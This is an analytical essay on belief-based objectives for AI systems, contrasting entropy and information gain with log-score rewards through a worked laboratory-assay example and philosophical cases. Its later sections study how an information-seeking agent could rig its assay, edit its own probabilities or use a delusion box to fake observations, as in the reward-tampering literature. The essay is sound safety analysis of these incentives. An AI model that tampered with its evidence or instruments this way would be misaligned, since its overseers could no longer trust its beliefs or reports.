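If a belief objective is really a payment for decisions, then ordinary rewards should also give a system reason to seek information. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic proof that they do in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Suppose a decision-maker can look at some evidence y before choosing an act, and looking does not itself reduce utility. Looking and then choosing the best act for each result has an expected utility of E[max over a of E(u | y)]. Taking the same act whatever the evidence shows yields at most max over a of E[u]. The first quantity cannot be smaller, because someone who has looked can still take the act they would have taken anyway. It is larger whenever some possible result would make a different act strictly better.

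The last condition separates an ordinary decision-maker from an information seeker. After one positive reading from the good assay, the system that earns 1 for naming the right theory will name A and be right with probability 0.9. A second run would remove 0.211 bits of entropy on average but add nothing to the system's expected reward, because even a negative reading would give it no reason to switch to B. Two further runs together would add 0.072, since two negatives would change its answer. Under the log score, every shift in belief changes the best report, so every informative test has some value. On this reading, an information seeker is a decision-maker whose decision is unusually sensitive to evidence.

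Researchers in active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience, often add a term for expected information gain to an agent's objective. These agents plan as though they would learn nothing along the way, and Wei (2024) shows in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* that the added term partly makes up for this simplification. An agent that plans correctly for a state reward already gathers information when doing so allows better choices later.

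Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions, and where one fails, a belief objective could differ from a state reward. One condition is that the decision-maker updates properly. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies which rules for revising beliefs make more information always better, and the paper's earlier title, "Bayes = Blackwell, Almost", roughly indicates the answer. Another condition is that the decision-maker is free to choose the best act afterwards. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (2021) describes an owner required by regulation to carry out costly maintenance once the probability of failure passes a threshold. If the owner would accept a greater risk and the probability is just below the threshold, the owner may prefer not to inspect.

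### Objectives that do not translate

*Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, 2021) describes an agent that has to locate a visitor in a museum. The agent earns its reward as soon as the probability it assigns to the visitor's most likely location passes a fixed threshold. Because the reward jumps at the threshold, it is not a convex function of the agent's belief, so no set of prediction actions can reproduce it.

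A reward of 1 for being more than 80 per cent sure is easy to confuse with the laboratory's offer of 1 for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, because both involve a threshold of 0.8. Suppose the system already gives A a probability of 0.9 and could run the good assay once more before collecting. Under the offer, the second run raises its expected payment from 0.50 to 0.77. Under the reward for being sure, the second run lowers its expected reward from 1 to 0.82, because a negative reading would return the system to even odds. A system with that reward would therefore refuse a free test, which an ordinary decision-maker who cared about the answer and was free to act on it would never do.

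The equivalence also fails for systems designed to preserve uncertainty, such as one that gathers data about a patient while keeping an eavesdropper ignorant. The equivalence requires a convex reward, but Molloy points out that most rewards for maximising uncertainty are concave. His results make such problems easier to solve approximately, but they do not turn these rewards into rewards for predictions.

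Wei proves that the information gain from a single step is concave in the belief, unlike negative entropy. The log score suggests why. Information gain rewards improvement on the system's last forecast, and a worse last forecast leaves more room to improve. This does no harm when the target is fixed, because the improvements add up to one final score, but it can matter a great deal when the system's actions change the target. Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, imagine a robot that is unsure of its own position and can move fast or slowly. Suppose it starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, a fast move adds 2 and a slow one adds 1, and its sensor then removes 1 bit. It ends with 4 bits after the fast move and 3 after the slow one, so negative entropy favours the slow move. Lauri and colleagues write that information gain favours the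 risky, fast move. By their own definition the gain is 1 bit for both moves, but their practical point holds, because the reward still gives the robot no reason to avoid getting lost.

The translation also requires that the reports have no effects of their own. In the proof by Satsangi and colleagues, prediction actions earn rewards but change neither the world nor later observations. If people read a forecast and act on it, a system rewarded by the log score could raise its score by publishing self-fulfilling forecasts. An objective computed privately from the system's beliefs does not create this incentive, so it is safer in this respect.

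The other condition is that a single system holds all the evidence when it reports. Lauri and Oliehoek (2020), in *Multi-agent active perception with prediction rewards*, studied teams whose members gather observations separately and pool them only at the end. They replaced the reward for the team's pooled belief with the average reward for the members' individual predictions, and proved that the resulting loss is bounded and sometimes zero. In the laboratory the loss would not be zero, because two agents that each run the good assay once and report separately have an average expected score of −0.469, while a report from their pooled readings would score −0.258.

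### Accuracy and confidence under a wrong model

The log-score identity averages over the system's own belief, so it equates entropy with the score the system expects to earn. The system will earn that score on average only if its likelihood model is right.

The jammed assay always reads positive, but the system still models it as correct nine times in ten. The table gives the entropy the system removes, starting from even odds, and the log score its reports would actually earn, averaged over equal numbers of laboratories where A is true and where B is true.

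| Evidence | Entropy removed | Average log score earned |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 bits | −1 |
| Working assay, one run | 0.531 bits | −0.469 |
| Jammed assay, one run | 0.531 bits | −1.737 |
| Jammed assay, two runs | 0.905 bits | −3.188 |

The belief objective rewards confidence, while the state reward depends on how accurate the system's reports are. Under the belief objective, the system scores as well with one run of the jammed assay as with one run of the working one, and higher still with two jammed runs. Under the state reward, it would have scored better by not running the jammed assay at all.

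Despite this gap, the two systems plan the same actions. A planner on the log score, starting from the same wrong likelihood model, also expects a score of −0.469 after one run, so it runs the jammed assay too. The difference appears in the rewards they receive. After two positive readings, the log score gives the system a penalty of 6.36 in every laboratory where B is true. Training on that score would push the system to be less confident or to stop using that assay. Entropy gives a reward of 0.905 bits in every laboratory, so training on it would not push the system to correct its errors, and a system able to choose which errors to make might even score higher by keeping them.

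The correction has a drawback, because somebody has to find out the answer before the laboratory can pay. A belief objective can be used without knowing the answer, which is much of its appeal in research, where the truth may take years to emerge. If nobody ever settles the question, the payment in the translation remains hypothetical.

Economists state the same limit as an assumption. David Blackwell's theorem relates the value of information to how informative its source is. According to *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025), the theorem applies to people who maximise expected utility and know how their signals arise. An information seeker with a wrong likelihood model does not meet the second condition.

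One current system deals with the problem by using both kinds of objective. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that looks for the equations behind chemical reactions, blood glucose and the firing of neurons. Its stated aim is to accurately forecast experiments it has not seen. It chooses experiments using an approximation to expected information gain, which Murphy calls a tractable surrogate for that aim. The true equation may not be among the program's candidates, and the information-gain calculation cannot detect this because it only distributes confidence among the models already on the list. The program therefore also compares its best model's predictions with real measurements, and asks a language model for new candidates if the error is too large. It can still get the equation wrong. After fifteen experiments on a reaction whose rate follows a simple power law,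 it had settled on an equation of a different form, with a prediction error of 0.115, above the 0.05 allowed.

### Whether the same behaviour means the same goal

Two objectives that recommend the same actions might still be different goals. Lauri and colleagues use a standard technique in which a designer adds a bonus for the current state and subtracts the discounted bonus for the next one. Over the long run, every course of action gains the same total, so the best policy does not change. In this case, few people would say that the system has acquired a new goal.

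The patent is a harder case. Suppose the laboratory rewards its system with the log score plus 1 if A is true. The system cannot affect which theory is true, and by conservation of expected evidence no test changes the expected value of the bonus, so it chooses the same experiments as before. But it now has a reason to prefer that A be true. If the target were instead something it could move, such as the goat in the field, a bonus for finding the goat in one corner would give it a reason to herd the goat there. The fact that two objectives lead to the same choices in one setting is weak evidence that they share a goal if they would lead to different choices once the system could do more.

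The translation between negative entropy and the log score passes that test. Satsangi and colleagues proved the two equivalent for cameras that only watch, but they note that the proof also covers systems that change what they observe. An agent rewarded at every step for low entropy about the goat's position would gain as much from building a fence as one that earns a log score at every step for reporting that position. New tools do not make their incentives differ, provided the reports remain private and both agents update correctly on the same likelihood model. This equivalence is much stronger than two objectives happening to agree about which assay to run.

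A defender of the view that belief objectives differ in kind can argue that the translation works in both directions. If an information seeker can be described as a forecaster on the log score, then that forecaster can equally be described as an information seeker, and neither description has priority. The defender can add that the log score is an odd sort of state reward, because it rewards agreement between a report and the world, whatever the world is like, whereas the patent rewards a fact about the world. Satsangi and colleagues write that an agent of this kind "has no preference for one state over another", so long as it knows which state it is in.

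Both points are fair, but they concern how to describe the goal. Translating the objective into a reward doesn't change the system's reasons for acting. An engineer who would hesitate to let a capable forecaster control the instruments that determine its score has just as much reason to hesitate when the objective is written as an entropy. If both systems rely on the same likelihood model, the information seeker will do as much as the forecaster to keep the refrigerator running.

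## The case that it depends on whether the system wants truth or certainty

The information seeker and the forecaster choose the same experiments as long as only evidence changes their beliefs. Suppose the laboratory's system can also edit its own stored probabilities. It has run no tests, so it gives theories A and B even odds, but it can overwrite the probability of A with 0.99. The system understands that the edit has nothing to do with which theory is true.

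| Option | Average fall in entropy | Expected log score, judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 bits | −1 |
| Run the good assay | 0.531 bits | −0.469 |
| Overwrite the probability of A | 0.919 bits | −3.329 |

A system that wants only to be certain will prefer the edit to the assay. One that wants its beliefs to be true would rather do nothing than make the edit, because there is an even chance that B is true, and the edit would leave it giving B a probability of only 0.01. After the edit, the system would expect a log score of −0.081, so entropy and expected score would still match under its new beliefs. But it has to decide whether to make the edit using the beliefs it holds beforehand.

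The third position is that an objective defined over a system's own beliefs is partly about the world if the system wants those beliefs to be true, because the world then has to agree with them. If the system wants only to be certain, the objective is about the system itself.

### Knowing and being certain

A juror can be certain that a defendant is guilty when he is innocent, but she cannot know that he is guilty unless he is. Philosophers therefore call knowledge factive, a point central to Timothy Williamson's theory of knowledge. A hypnotist could satisfy the juror's desire to be certain by changing only her state of mind, but satisfying her desire to know whether the defendant is guilty also depends on what he did.

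Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, separates a state of mind from what it represents. Someone connected to the machine would feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to write the novel and not merely to have the experience of writing it. The machine could similarly offer a scientist the experience of discovering which theory is true, along with complete confidence in the result. She would have no complaint once inside, so if she refuses, it is because she judges the offer by her current belief that the machine's answer would have no connection with which theory is true.

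The thought experiment shows that a person can want more than a state of mind. Whether a machine does depends on what it computes, and belief objectives differ in this respect. Lindley's expected information gain assigns the edit no value, because it counts only changes in belief that come from an observation. A reward equal to the fall in entropy of the system's stored numbers assigns the edit 0.919 bits. The two objectives score every assay the same, so a designer could easily intend one and build the other.

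### Direction of fit

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019), take an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective records the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers say that beliefs, like the record, have a mind-to-world direction of fit, and desires, like the list, have a world-to-mind direction of fit.

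Konek and Levinstein read this as a theory of what makes acts and beliefs good. An act is good to the extent that it causes what the agent wants, whereas a belief is good only to the extent that it is accurate, regardless of what it causes. They apply this even to God. If God believes there is light when there is none, the belief is mistaken. If the belief then causes light, it becomes accurate, but its accuracy is still all that makes it good.

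An information seeker's posterior resembles the detective's record, in that it is mistaken if it fails to match the facts. Its objective resembles a shopping list on which the only item is a good record. The detective can get a good record by following the man more closely, but she can also write down "butter" and then slip some into his basket. She would then know the butter was there because she put it there, just as an agent that has fenced in a goat knows where the goat is. A desire for knowledge can therefore give an agent a reason to arrange the facts, though not to falsify its record.

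A narrower desire would rule that out too. Konek and Levinstein imagine someone who wants a birthday present to match his partner's desires. He could buy her socks and give her a pill that makes her want socks, or he could notice what she already wants and buy that. The pill would probably produce the closer match, but in the wrong way. A system could likewise want its beliefs to match the world only by changing the beliefs to fit the world, in which case it would get nothing from the fence.

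### One false belief for many true ones

Even a system that wants true beliefs might accept a false one for the sake of its other beliefs. The dispute over epistemic consequentialism is partly about whether that could ever be rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines this as the view that what it is right to believe depends solely on how good the consequences are. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* presents the consequentialist's case that people ought to believe what fits their evidence because doing so gives them the best chance of reaching the truth.

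The usual version of the goal of truth counts true beliefs as good and false ones as bad. It needs both parts, for a reason philosophers trace to William James. Someone who cared only about having true beliefs could succeed by believing everything, and believing nothing would satisfy someone who cared only about avoiding false ones.

In *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, Berker (2013) tests the view on a case that Roderick Firth invented and Richard Fumerton adapted. An atheist scientist needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. She is too bad a liar to fool its review board, so she would have to come to believe in God. The grant would pay for research that gave her many new true beliefs and corrected many false ones. If we simply count true and false beliefs, she should believe in God, but Berker expects most people to agree that the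 belief would be unjustified.

The laboratory's system could face the same choice. Suppose it gives theory B a probability of 0.99, and a sponsor offers to pay for a hundred good assays on other questions, all now at even odds, if the system lowers that probability to 0.01. By its present beliefs, the change would lower its expected log score by about 6.5 bits, and the assays would raise it by 53.1 bits. A system that maximises its total score and can choose what to believe will accept the offer.

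Berker objects to the totalling. He argues that whether a belief is justified does not depend on whether it helps its owner reach the truth about other propositions. He calls this the separateness of propositions, after the complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. He leaves room for debate in ethics, since everyone accepts that it is sometimes right to impose a loss on one person to benefit others, but he thinks there is "no wiggle room" about beliefs.

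A consequentialist can reply that only the accuracy of a person's present beliefs counts, which makes the scientist's future discoveries irrelevant. Berker finds this ad hoc, and points out that people who deliberate want to reach the right answer eventually. He also offers a case the reply does not cover. Three propositions are equally plausible but cannot all be true, and a friend who knows the solution says that exactly one is false. Someone who gives up on the puzzle and goes back to believing all three has two true beliefs and one false one, which is a net gain at that moment, but Berker thinks she should suspend judgement.

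This last case is a weaker objection to a system that works with probabilities. Suppose its penalty for each proposition is the square of the gap between its probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Fully believing all three propositions gives a total penalty of 1, while assigning each a probability of two-thirds gives only 0.67, whichever one is false, so the scoring rule already favours caution. The rule doesn't resolve the case of the scientist, whose false belief raises overall accuracy by causing other beliefs to improve.

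### The children in the summerhouse

In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves published a set of cases in which a belief influences the facts it concerns, or other facts the believer has views about. In the best known, which Konek and Levinstein reproduce, Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps. A child is playing on the grass in front of her, and ten more children, who can read her mind, are in a summerhouse. Each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is the probability Emily gives to there being a child in front of her. If she is certain that the child is there (x = 1), each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, and if she is certain that the grass is empty (x = 0), all ten will come out.

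Emily has eleven beliefs to score, one about the child on the grass and one about each of the others. Konek and Levinstein use the squared penalty and add up the results, so lower is better. Suppose Emily knows how the children decide and sets her probability for each of the ten to its actual chance. For an event with chance p, someone who gives it probability p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Emily's expected total is therefore:

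(1 − x)² + 10 × (1 − x/2)(x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

If Emily believes that the child she sees on the grass is there, her total penalty is 2.5. If she gives the child's presence a probability of one half, the total is 2.125, and if she denies it, the total is 1. Denying it adds one point for the child on the grass but removes the 2.5 points for the other ten. Anyone who scores beliefs by the accuracy they bring about therefore has to advise Emily to deny that a child in plain view is there.

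Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. The log score gives an infinite penalty for certainty in a falsehood, so Emily would not lower her probability for the visible child all the way to 0. She would still do best to lower it to about 0.06, which would cut her expected penalty from 10 bits to about 6. Konek and Levinstein acknowledge that for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a case where accepting a bribe of this kind increases expected accuracy.

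The problem is worse if the objective is to minimize entropy. Emily's beliefs contain 10 bits of uncertainty if she trusts her eyes, and none if she denies that there is a child on the grass and is sure the others will come out. Someone seeking accuracy who accepts the false belief in order to be right about the other children still counts it as a loss of accuracy, whereas someone who wanted only certainty would see no loss.

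### Scoring the belief against the world as it is

Konek and Levinstein reply by separating the state of having certain beliefs from the act of adopting them. They judge the act by its effects, like any other act, and the state by how well it fits the world as it is, with no credit for changes that adopting the beliefs would cause. The two methods give different answers if Emily currently believes her eyes.

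| Set of beliefs | Expected penalty if Emily adopts it | Expected penalty against the world as it is |
|---|---|---|
| There is a child on the grass, and each of the others has an even chance of coming out | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| There is no child on the grass, and all the others will come out | 1 | 6 |

The 6 is one point for the child on the grass plus half a point for each of the other ten, since each has an even chance of staying inside. By this measure, Emily has no reason to prefer the second set of beliefs to her own.

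Suppose Emily takes the bribe. All ten children come out, and her penalty is 1. A set of beliefs that also included the child on the grass would have a penalty of 0. Konek and Levinstein count a person as epistemically irrational if she prefers some other set of beliefs to her own, or ought to on her evidence, so they count Emily as irrational once she has taken the bribe. They accept that taking it was her best choice if she cared only about accuracy. They compare taking the bribe to persuading oneself, for practical reasons, that an unfaithful partner is faithful.

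This verdict depends on something outside Emily's probabilities, which imply that the grass is empty and her beliefs contain no errors. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to estimate the accuracy of her beliefs using the chances she knows from her evidence when her probabilities conflict with those chances. They concede that this rule is not fully general, since a case could reward her for being wrong about the chances themselves. A belief objective has no equivalent rule and would give the bribed Emily a perfect score. A designer would need a separate record of the evidence to detect her mistake.

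The reply also allows for situations in which every belief is irrational. Konek and Levinstein describe Alice, whose insecure boss will promote her only if she thinks her chances of promotion are below one half. If she does think so, she ought to be certain of promotion, and otherwise she ought to be certain of refusal, so whatever she believes, she should prefer to believe something else. Konek and Levinstein attribute this to the way the world is rather than to a flaw in their theory.

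### Beliefs that make themselves true

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* (2017), agrees that accepting a bribe like Emily's is irrational but doubts that accuracy can explain why. In Carr's main example, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her confidence that she will do it. The student starts with a confidence of 0.5, and the news gives her no reason to raise or lower it. On Carr's assumptions, Bayes' rule leaves her at 0.5, with an expected squared penalty of 0.25.

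If she could make herself certain of either success or failure, that outcome would follow and her penalty would be 0. A rule that scores beliefs by their consequences therefore requires certainty, but it scores certainty of success and certainty of failure equally. Carr finds it strange that the same evidence could support complete confidence and complete disbelief but nothing in between.

Scoring against the world as it is avoids this result. From the student's starting point, certainty of success has an expected penalty of 0.5, since it would be exactly right in half the cases and completely wrong in the other half. Staying where she is has a lower expected penalty of 0.25. Yet she knows that if she became certain of success, she would be right. Carr concludes that this 0.5 cannot be the expected inaccuracy of any belief she might actually hold, because the calculation includes situations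 where nobody holds that belief. Carr still favours rules of this kind because their results are sensible, but argues that they need some justification other than the pursuit of accuracy.

Konek and Levinstein use the example of a birthday present to answer a version of this objection. They argue that a policy can be a good means to accuracy achieved in the right way, even if another policy would produce more accuracy. That seems a fair description of what people want from beliefs. But accepting it means granting Carr's point that accuracy alone doesn't explain the verdict, since the explanation now depends on how the accuracy comes about.

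Carr also objects to an earlier version of the split between acts and states, by the philosopher James Joyce. When a bribe leaves someone with a defective set of beliefs, a critic can approve of the act and condemn the result. But when the student jumps to certainty of success, there is nothing wrong with the resulting belief, because her chance of success is now 1. The critic can condemn only the jump, which the pursuit of accuracy recommends.

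In a parallel case from Greaves, Bob's chance of leaping across a chasm equals his confidence that he will make it. Konek and Levinstein avoid the contradiction by holding that Bob is epistemically rational at any level of confidence, so they cannot object if he talks himself into certainty without new evidence. Their standard requires following the evidence in Emily's case, where the bribe leaves a visible error, but not in Bob's, where the belief removes the error by changing the facts. A published AI forecast might do the same if people acted on it.

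### Choosing an experiment

Konek and Levinstein's reply at best shows how a system could hold its beliefs to a standard of truth without trying to bring anything about. It does not extend to acts, such as choosing an experiment. They see no reason why someone could not rate building the Large Hadron Collider, reading a sister's diary or choosing a breakfast cereal by how much accuracy each would produce, but they write that such a rating is practical "whether you care primarily about accuracy or apple pie".

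The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, by contrast, counts gathering evidence among the activities that epistemic norms govern. But even if choosing an assay is an epistemic matter, the assay's value still lies in the reading it causes and the change in belief that follows. Unlike a belief, which a critic can compare with the facts even if nobody holds it, an assay has to be run before there is a reading to compare.

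Berker applies his ban on trade-offs only to the evaluation of beliefs, so it does not carry over to experiments either. A biologist who grinds up a specimen to sequence its DNA gives up the chance to study its anatomy. Researchers with one dose of reagent left must decide which question to leave open. Few people would call these choices irrational, even though they trade knowledge of one thing for knowledge of another.

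Konek and Levinstein's standard for beliefs suits what they call a pure observer, someone "who sees no particular value in influencing the system she is investigating". LawZero's estimator, which only reports probabilities, comes close to this description. An information seeker's posterior can meet the same standard, but the seeker runs experiments as a means to an end. Direction of fit therefore supports distinguishing the estimator from the information seeker, but not the information seeker from a system with an ordinary reward, because the latter two both choose acts for their effects.

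Whether a system wants truth or certainty still affects how it acts. Suppose the laboratory's system wants to make its beliefs true by fitting them to the facts. It will not overwrite its probabilities, and it has no use for a fence around the goat. It will turn on the refrigerator, and if it suspects that the assay has jammed, it will want someone to repair it. A system that wants only certainty and can edit its own memory needs neither the refrigerator nor the assay, so it has less reason to act on the laboratory than the system that wants truth.

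## Whether an information seeker would tamper with its evidence

A system that cannot edit its own probabilities may still be able to fake the observations that change them. Ring and Orseau (2011) explored this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a thought experiment in which every observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. The box's program initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it to output whatever the agent chooses. The world outside cannot read the program or react to it.

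### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. A reward seeker, whose reward arrives as part of its observations, can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), because the reward in a world without the box is at most 1. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r). This threshold is two-thirds if the agent could earn half the maximum reward without the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to exceed the threshold.

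Ring and Orseau argue that a goal seeker and a prediction seeker will both use the box, although it stops them from observing the world outside. A goal seeker reaches its goal when it observes a particular sequence, and it prefers to get there sooner. The box can display the sequence immediately, while bringing it about in the world usually takes longer. A prediction seeker scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it has the box produce something easy to predict, such as an endless string of zeros.

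The knowledge seeker prefers histories that it would have thought improbable, because these rule out the most worlds. Suppose it could be in any of eight equally probable worlds, each with a delusion box attached and each producing a different sequence of three yes-or-no observations. If the agent makes the box output three yeses, it sees the same thing in all eight worlds and eliminates none of them. If it lets the real observations through, each one halves the remaining worlds, and after three only the true one is left. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", and that it may be the best design for a general intelligence.

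Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and "arguments" because most of them fall short of theorems and proofs. Hibbard (2012) likewise writes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments about the other three agents "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". The argument about the knowledge seeker is also limited to a version of the agent that already knows which world it is in, and Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Their conclusion also allows for occasional use of the box. An agent that wants to learn about its whole environment has some reason to try the box, since the box is part of it.

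### Noise and information

In the example of the eight worlds, the agent knows what the box will output. Suppose instead that the box can toss a fair coin and show the result. The knowledge seeker's utility is higher the less probable its whole history was in advance. Three real observations lower that probability to 1/8, where it stays if the world has nothing new to show. Ten coin tosses lower it to 1/1024, so the agent does better by watching the coin. Hibbard (2014) noted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agent's resistance may depend on the box being unable to generate random observations.

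The trouble lies in how the agent measures knowledge. Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker chooses actions that maximise the entropy of its observations, and that entropy has two parts:

H(y) = I(θ; y) + H(y | θ)

The first part is the expected information gain about the target θ. The second is noise, which would remain even for someone who already knew θ. A reading from the good assay contains 0.469 bits of noise, and a reading from a spoiled assay is all noise. A machine that displays a random number from 1 to 256 has 8 bits of entropy and gives no information about either theory, yet an entropy seeker would value it eight times as highly as the good assay.

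Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the two objectives coincide when every candidate world is deterministic, because the noise term is then zero. In random worlds they differ, and noise distracts the entropy seeker from telling the worlds apart. Leike also gives an example in which missing readings cause the problem. One action produces a reading that identifies the true world, but nine times in ten the world ends before the reading arrives. Another action produces the same reading in both worlds, and the world ends before it arrives half the time. The entropy formula, applied only to the readings that might arrive, gives 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 = 0.432 for the informative action and 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 for the useless one. Expected information gain ranks them correctly, giving 0.1 bits for the informative action and 0 for the useless one.

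Orseau et al. replaced the entropy seeker with an agent that maximises information gain, and showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information. The new agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, so it does not need to keep using a delusion box to know what the box would do.

A short proof shows why a delusion box cannot help such an agent learn about a fixed target. Let y be the real observation and z the output of the box, whose program can use y and toss coins but has no other access to θ. The information that y and z together carry about θ can be added up in either order:

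I(θ; y) + I(θ; z | y) = I(θ; z) + I(θ; y | z)

Someone who already has y learns nothing more about θ from z, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(θ; z) ≤ I(θ; y), which is the data processing inequality. Whatever program the agent writes, it learns at most as much about the target from the box's output as it would have learned from the real observation.

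The inequality allows ties. A program that only relabels the observations loses no information, and once the agent is certain of the answer, every program scores zero. At that point the objective gives the agent no reason to use the box or to avoid it. The proof assumes that the agent's likelihood model describes the box correctly.

### Repairing the assay and rigging it

In the laboratory, the system might act on its assay in ways that look similar from outside but affect its objective differently. Suppose it has only the poor assay, which is right six times in ten, and can have a robot arm recalibrate it. If recalibration makes the assay right nine times in ten, the expected information gain from one reading rises from 0.029 to 0.531 bits. The system has changed an instrument to raise its objective, perhaps without permission, but it has not tampered with the evidence, because it now learns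 more about which theory is true.

Suppose instead that the system uses the arm to rig a good assay so that it always reads positive. If the system's likelihood model includes the rigging, a positive reading has probability 1 under both theories. Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5, the same as before. The system gains 0 bits, however many readings it takes, and has lost a good instrument.

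The result changes if the system's planner and updating rule use different models of the assay. The planner, which works out the consequences of actions, correctly predicts that a rigged assay will always read positive. The updating rule, which turns readings into probabilities, still treats every reading as correct nine times in ten. Each positive reading then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.9/0.1 = 9. After three readings the odds are 729 to 1, so the system gives A a probability of 729/730, or about 0.9986. Its entropy has fallen by 0.985 bits, from 1 to 0.015.

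Three untampered readings would yield less information on average. All three agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, which leaves 0.015 bits of entropy. Otherwise they split two to one, and two opposite readings cancel out, so the favoured theory has probability 0.9 and 0.469 bits remain. The expected entropy is 0.73 × 0.015 + 0.27 × 0.469 = 0.138 bits, and the expected gain is 0.862 bits.

| Readings | Honest assay, expected gain | Rigged assay, updating rule includes the rigging | Rigged assay, updating rule ignores it |
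|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 bits | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 2 | 0.742 bits | 0 bits | 0.905 bits |
| 3 | 0.862 bits | 0 bits | 0.985 bits |

Rigging the assay has no advantage for a single reading, because any reading from a good assay, positive or negative, removes 0.531 bits of uncertainty. Rigging helps when readings are repeated, because rigged readings never contradict each other as unrigged ones sometimes do. Three positives would not look suspicious to anyone checking the results, since an unrigged assay produces three matching readings 73 per cent of the time.

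Rigging the assay to read negative would work just as well. The system is still neutral between A and B, as defenders of belief objectives say, but this does not stop it from tampering. If it rigs the assay to read positive and B is true, it ends up assigning B a probability of 1 in 730.

### Why exact Bayesian reasoning protects the evidence

Conservation of expected evidence depends on using the same probabilities to predict readings and to learn from them, as an exact Bayesian does. In the rigged laboratory, the planner gives a positive first reading a probability of 1, while the updating rule gives it 0.5. The planner therefore predicts that the probability of A will rise from 0.5 to 0.9 after one reading and to 0.9986 after three. If a planner can predict which way the system's beliefs about a fixed target will drift, the planner and the updating rule must assign different probabilities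 to the evidence.

The planner has an incentive to rig the assay when it models the effects of its actions more accurately than the updating rule does. If both ignore the rigging, the planner expects 0.862 bits from three readings whether or not it rigs the assay, so it has no reason to do so. If only the updating rule accounts for the rigging, the planner might rig the assay by accident but would gain nothing. Improving only the planner can therefore make a safe system unsafe.

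A system that learns by trial and error may not need a planner to start tampering with its evidence. Its designers might reward it for the fall in entropy that the updating rule calculates. If it then happens to jam the assay during training, the calculated falls will tend to be larger than usual over repeated readings, and training would favour whatever caused the jam.

An updating rule that allows for faults is harder to exploit. Suppose the rule includes a 20 per cent chance that the assay is stuck, with positive and negative equally likely. Three matching readings now raise the probability of the favoured theory only to 0.871, because a stuck assay would also have produced them, and remove 0.446 bits of uncertainty. A two-to-one split proves that the assay is not stuck and removes 0.531 bits. A planner that knows the assay currently works would expect to remove 0.469 bits with three honest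 readings and 0.446 with three rigged ones, so it no longer gains by rigging them.

A smaller allowance is not enough. If the rule allows for a 10 per cent chance of a stuck assay, rigged readings remove 0.644 bits of uncertainty, more than the 0.614 bits expected from honest ones. The allowance must also cover the fault the system can cause. If the rule allows only for an assay stuck on positive, the system can rig the assay to read negative and still remove 0.985 bits.

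### How a planner and an updating rule come to disagree

Designers often have to write the likelihood model themselves, while the planner can learn from experience. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that tries to infer what its user wants from the user's feedback. The agent never observes the user's true intention, so it cannot learn from data how feedback relates to that intention, and the designer has to specify the relation. One proposal is to assume that the user is roughly rational and more likely to give feedback that serves the intended task, but this assumption does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. If the planner learned how people respond to pressure, it could therefore contain information about corrupted feedback that the likelihood model lacks.

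The planner and the updating rule may also receive different information. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has some reason to keep its observations accurate if it needs them to make decisions. If the reward depends on a separate set of observations, the agent has a stronger incentive to tamper, because it can fake those without losing any information it needs. For example, a laboratory system's planner might watch an assay through a camera while its updating rule receives only the word "positive" or "negative". The planner could then rig the assay and still see everything it needed.

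Approximate reasoning could give a planner another way to raise confidence. He et al. found that language models tend to move further towards the answer they already favour as they reason. If a designer used such a model as the updating rule, a planner could make the model more confident by having it reason for longer, without running an experiment or touching an instrument.

The experiment generator proposed for Scientist AI, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, avoids the problem. It learns from simulated outcomes, which the system draws from the same likelihoods it uses to score them. If those likelihoods leave out the rigging, a rigged assay scores the same on average as an unrigged one. If they include it, the rigged assay scores 0. Either way, the generator never learns to favor rigging. It could learn to do so if designers trained it on the measured fall in entropy after real experiments.

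### Tracing the incentive through a diagram

The assay figures apply to one laboratory, but a causal influence diagram can show where an incentive might arise before anyone has numbers for it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) develops the method. The diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one for its utility and others for the relevant features of the world, with an arrow wherever one node directly affects another.

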